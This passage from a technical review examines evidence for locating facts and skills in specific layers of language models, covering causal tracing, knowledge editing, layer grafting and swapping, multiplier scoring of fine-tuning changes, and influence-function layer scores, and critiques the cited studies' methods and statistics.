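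Later work is mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. These are only a few examples, but they suggest tracing may be too unstable to assign a fact to a single layer.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Tracing, ablation and gradient scores broadly agreed about where the models recall facts. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream. The LLaDA result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit that fact. Tracing scores and editing success can rise and fall together across layers even if tracing a given fact does not help to edit it. The comparison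 also averaged scores over groups of neighbouring layers, which smooths out differences between layers and can raise the correlation.

Results were more favourable to tracing in two studies of models that process sound or images. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers with larger tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to the traced layers of Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for edits to the last three layers. The traced layers did clearly better on one test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9) but worse on one test of side effects (17.4 against 19.8, where higher is better).

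Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can easily mislead. They chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, and the same kind of edit to random heads did much less, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

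They then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning attention output matrices throughout the model, but editing random heads often worked just as well. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were also as effective, though none of the five distinguished true from false answers well. The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, but it shows why an edit at a supposed location needs to be compared with equally optimised edits elsewhere.

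### Moving layers between versions of a model

Causal tracing copies a layer's output. Researchers can also copy its weights from one fine-tuned version of a model to another. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) calls this grafting and defines the combined model as

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

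Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\gamma$ is 1 for each weight taken from the fine-tuned model and 0 for the rest. Grafting tests whether the copied weights are sufficient for the new skill, given the rest of the model. Since the fine-tuned model started from the pretrained weights, grafting transfers only the changes made by fine-tuning. The test can therefore locate an improvement, but not the abilities the pretrained model already had.

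Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics and others on general tasks in another language. They then combined the middle layers of a mathematics model with the first and last few layers of a language model. The table gives average accuracy on school mathematics problems in each language:

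| Language | Original model | Language model | Mathematics model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.5% |

The combined model was best in Swahili and Telugu but worse than the mathematics model in Bengali and Japanese. So the middle layers can supply much of the gain in mathematics, but taking the outer layers from the language model does not always improve the result.

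The researchers also reset the first five and last two layers of the mathematics models to their original weights, and the models kept their gains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because fine-tuning had barely changed the first half of the model.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested location more strictly in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* by comparing grafts at different depths. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set had a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a version trained to reason. They measured how similar the activations at each point in a model were to those at every other point, and chose a span of layers whose place in this pattern of similarities shifted most during reasoning training. They then copied that span, 15–35% of the layers, from the reasoning model into the instruction-following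 one.

Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 mathematics problems used to choose the span, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. Grafts of the same size that did not overlap the span lowered accuracy on average. The chosen span beat the average of the other positions in all 18 pairings of model and test, which is good evidence that the position matters.

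The transfer was partly specific to mathematics. In five of the six sets, the reasoning model scored 7.6 to 21.8 points higher on factual recall than the instruction-following model, but the grafted model scored closer to the instruction-following model. The grafts also made solutions longer, so some of the gain may come from a tendency to write more. When the researchers forced five ungrafted models to keep writing, two did better on the 87 problems than their grafted versions, but on the competition problems the grafted versions did better in four of the five cases.

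The same paper gives an example of weights that are sufficient without being necessary. Copying layers 13–18 from a medical version of Llama into its parent raised the parent's score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two-thirds of the gap between the two models. But copying the parent's version of those layers into the medical model did not lower its score, which went from 73.0% to 73.8%, a difference that could be chance. An ablation-style test on the medical model alone would not have shown that these layers can raise the parent's score.

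Other transplants show why comparisons and sample sizes matter. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) copied attention patterns between versions of a model that differ in how far cues in the prompt bias their answers. In the Tulu models, copying the patterns in a group of middle layers transferred almost 90% of the difference, while copying those in random sets of six layers outside that group always transferred less than 30%. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Learning* that a transplant doubled a model's accuracy, but only from three to six correct answers out of 50, in the best of several settings.

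A grafting experiment in *ReasonAny* (2026) also seems to contradict gradient scores, but it is clearer evidence about which weights are safe to change than about where reasoning is stored. *ReasonAny* added some of the weight changes from reasoning training to the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the 10% of weights with the smallest gradients gave 83.2% on school mathematics problems, while changing those with the largest gradients made the model collapse. The paper concludes that reasoning lies mainly in weights with small gradients. But the first model may have scored well because changing insensitive weights left the base model's own ability intact, and the second may have collapsed because changing only sensitive weights broke it.

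### Which changes does fine-tuning need?

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, scored the changes themselves. They fine-tuned models to answer like helpful assistants, which is what they mean by alignment, until the loss stopped improving. Then they froze the weights and put an adjustable multiplier between 0 and 1 on each change:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i,\text{original}} + \sigma(s_i)\,\Delta\theta_i$$

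Here $\sigma$ turns any number $s_i$ into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $s_i$ to reduce the loss, so a change that helps more should keep a larger multiplier. In the paper, a layer is a single weight matrix, and Llama-2-7B has 225 of them.

The researchers kept the top 75% of matrices for each of three datasets. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of matrices in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between datasets was 0.89 to 0.93, compared with 0.60 for two random sets of that size. Because chance overlap is so high, the matrices left out are more informative. An overlap of 0.90 means that two datasets agree on about 84% of the matrices to leave out, far more than the 25% expected by chance.

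Different random seeds on the same dataset gave overlaps of 0.91 to 0.92, so changing the dataset made little more difference than changing the seed. The overlap between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B was only 0.70. The pattern seems to depend more on the model than on the dataset.

These scores come closest to the fourth sense of importance, where a model changes when it learns. They differ from plasticity in measuring how useful a change is rather than how large it is. They are weak evidence of which layers the original model needs. Abbes and colleagues found that the layers that change most in smaller transformers tend to be the less necessary ones.

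An effective layer to train may also be far from where a behaviour arises. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) trained a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B to give answers that people prefer. Training the first layer gave a win rate of 14.9% on a test of answer quality, compared with 4.0% for the last. Changing the first layer can alter what every later layer computes, so training it may work well even if that layer stores nothing about people's preferences.

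### Scoring layers by the influence of training examples

Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LAYERIF*, rate a layer by how training examples act through it. They use influence functions, which estimate how the loss on test examples would change if one training example counted for slightly more. For training example $z_i$ and layer $l$, the score is

$$I_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \nabla_l\,\ell(v_j)^{\top} H_l^{-1}\, \nabla_l\,\ell(z_i)$$

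where $v_j$ are the test examples, $\nabla_l\,\ell$ is the gradient of the loss over the layer's weights, and $H_l$ contains the second derivatives. In the basic version, a layer's total is the sum of its positive values over all the training examples.

Askari and colleagues take a high total to mean that the layer is undertrained, because the loss still responds strongly to training examples there. They do not treat it as a sign that the layer holds an ability. This interpretation is closest to the fourth sense, although it predicts what a layer could learn instead of measuring how much it changes.

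The direction of the score is unclear, however. When a training example's gradient points the same way as the test gradient, the formula usually gives a positive value, and giving that example more weight should reduce the test loss. But the paper says that positive values mark harmful examples. It also says in one place that pruning should remove the most weights from layers with low totals, and in another that it should remove the most from undertrained layers, which have high totals.

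The practical gains were small. Using the scores to choose the number of small trainable modules in each layer of Mistral-7B gave an average accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 81.0% for the best competing method. Using them to choose how many weights to delete from each layer gave 58.8%, compared with 58.5% when every layer lost the same share.

The rankings also depend heavily on the method used to estimate influence. When Askari and colleagues switched to a simpler method that ignores second derivatives, the rank correlation between the new allocation and the original ranged from −0.69 to 0.44 across five datasets. They conclude that the simpler method fails to capture how well each layer is trained. That may be right, but the disagreement alone does not show which method is wrong.
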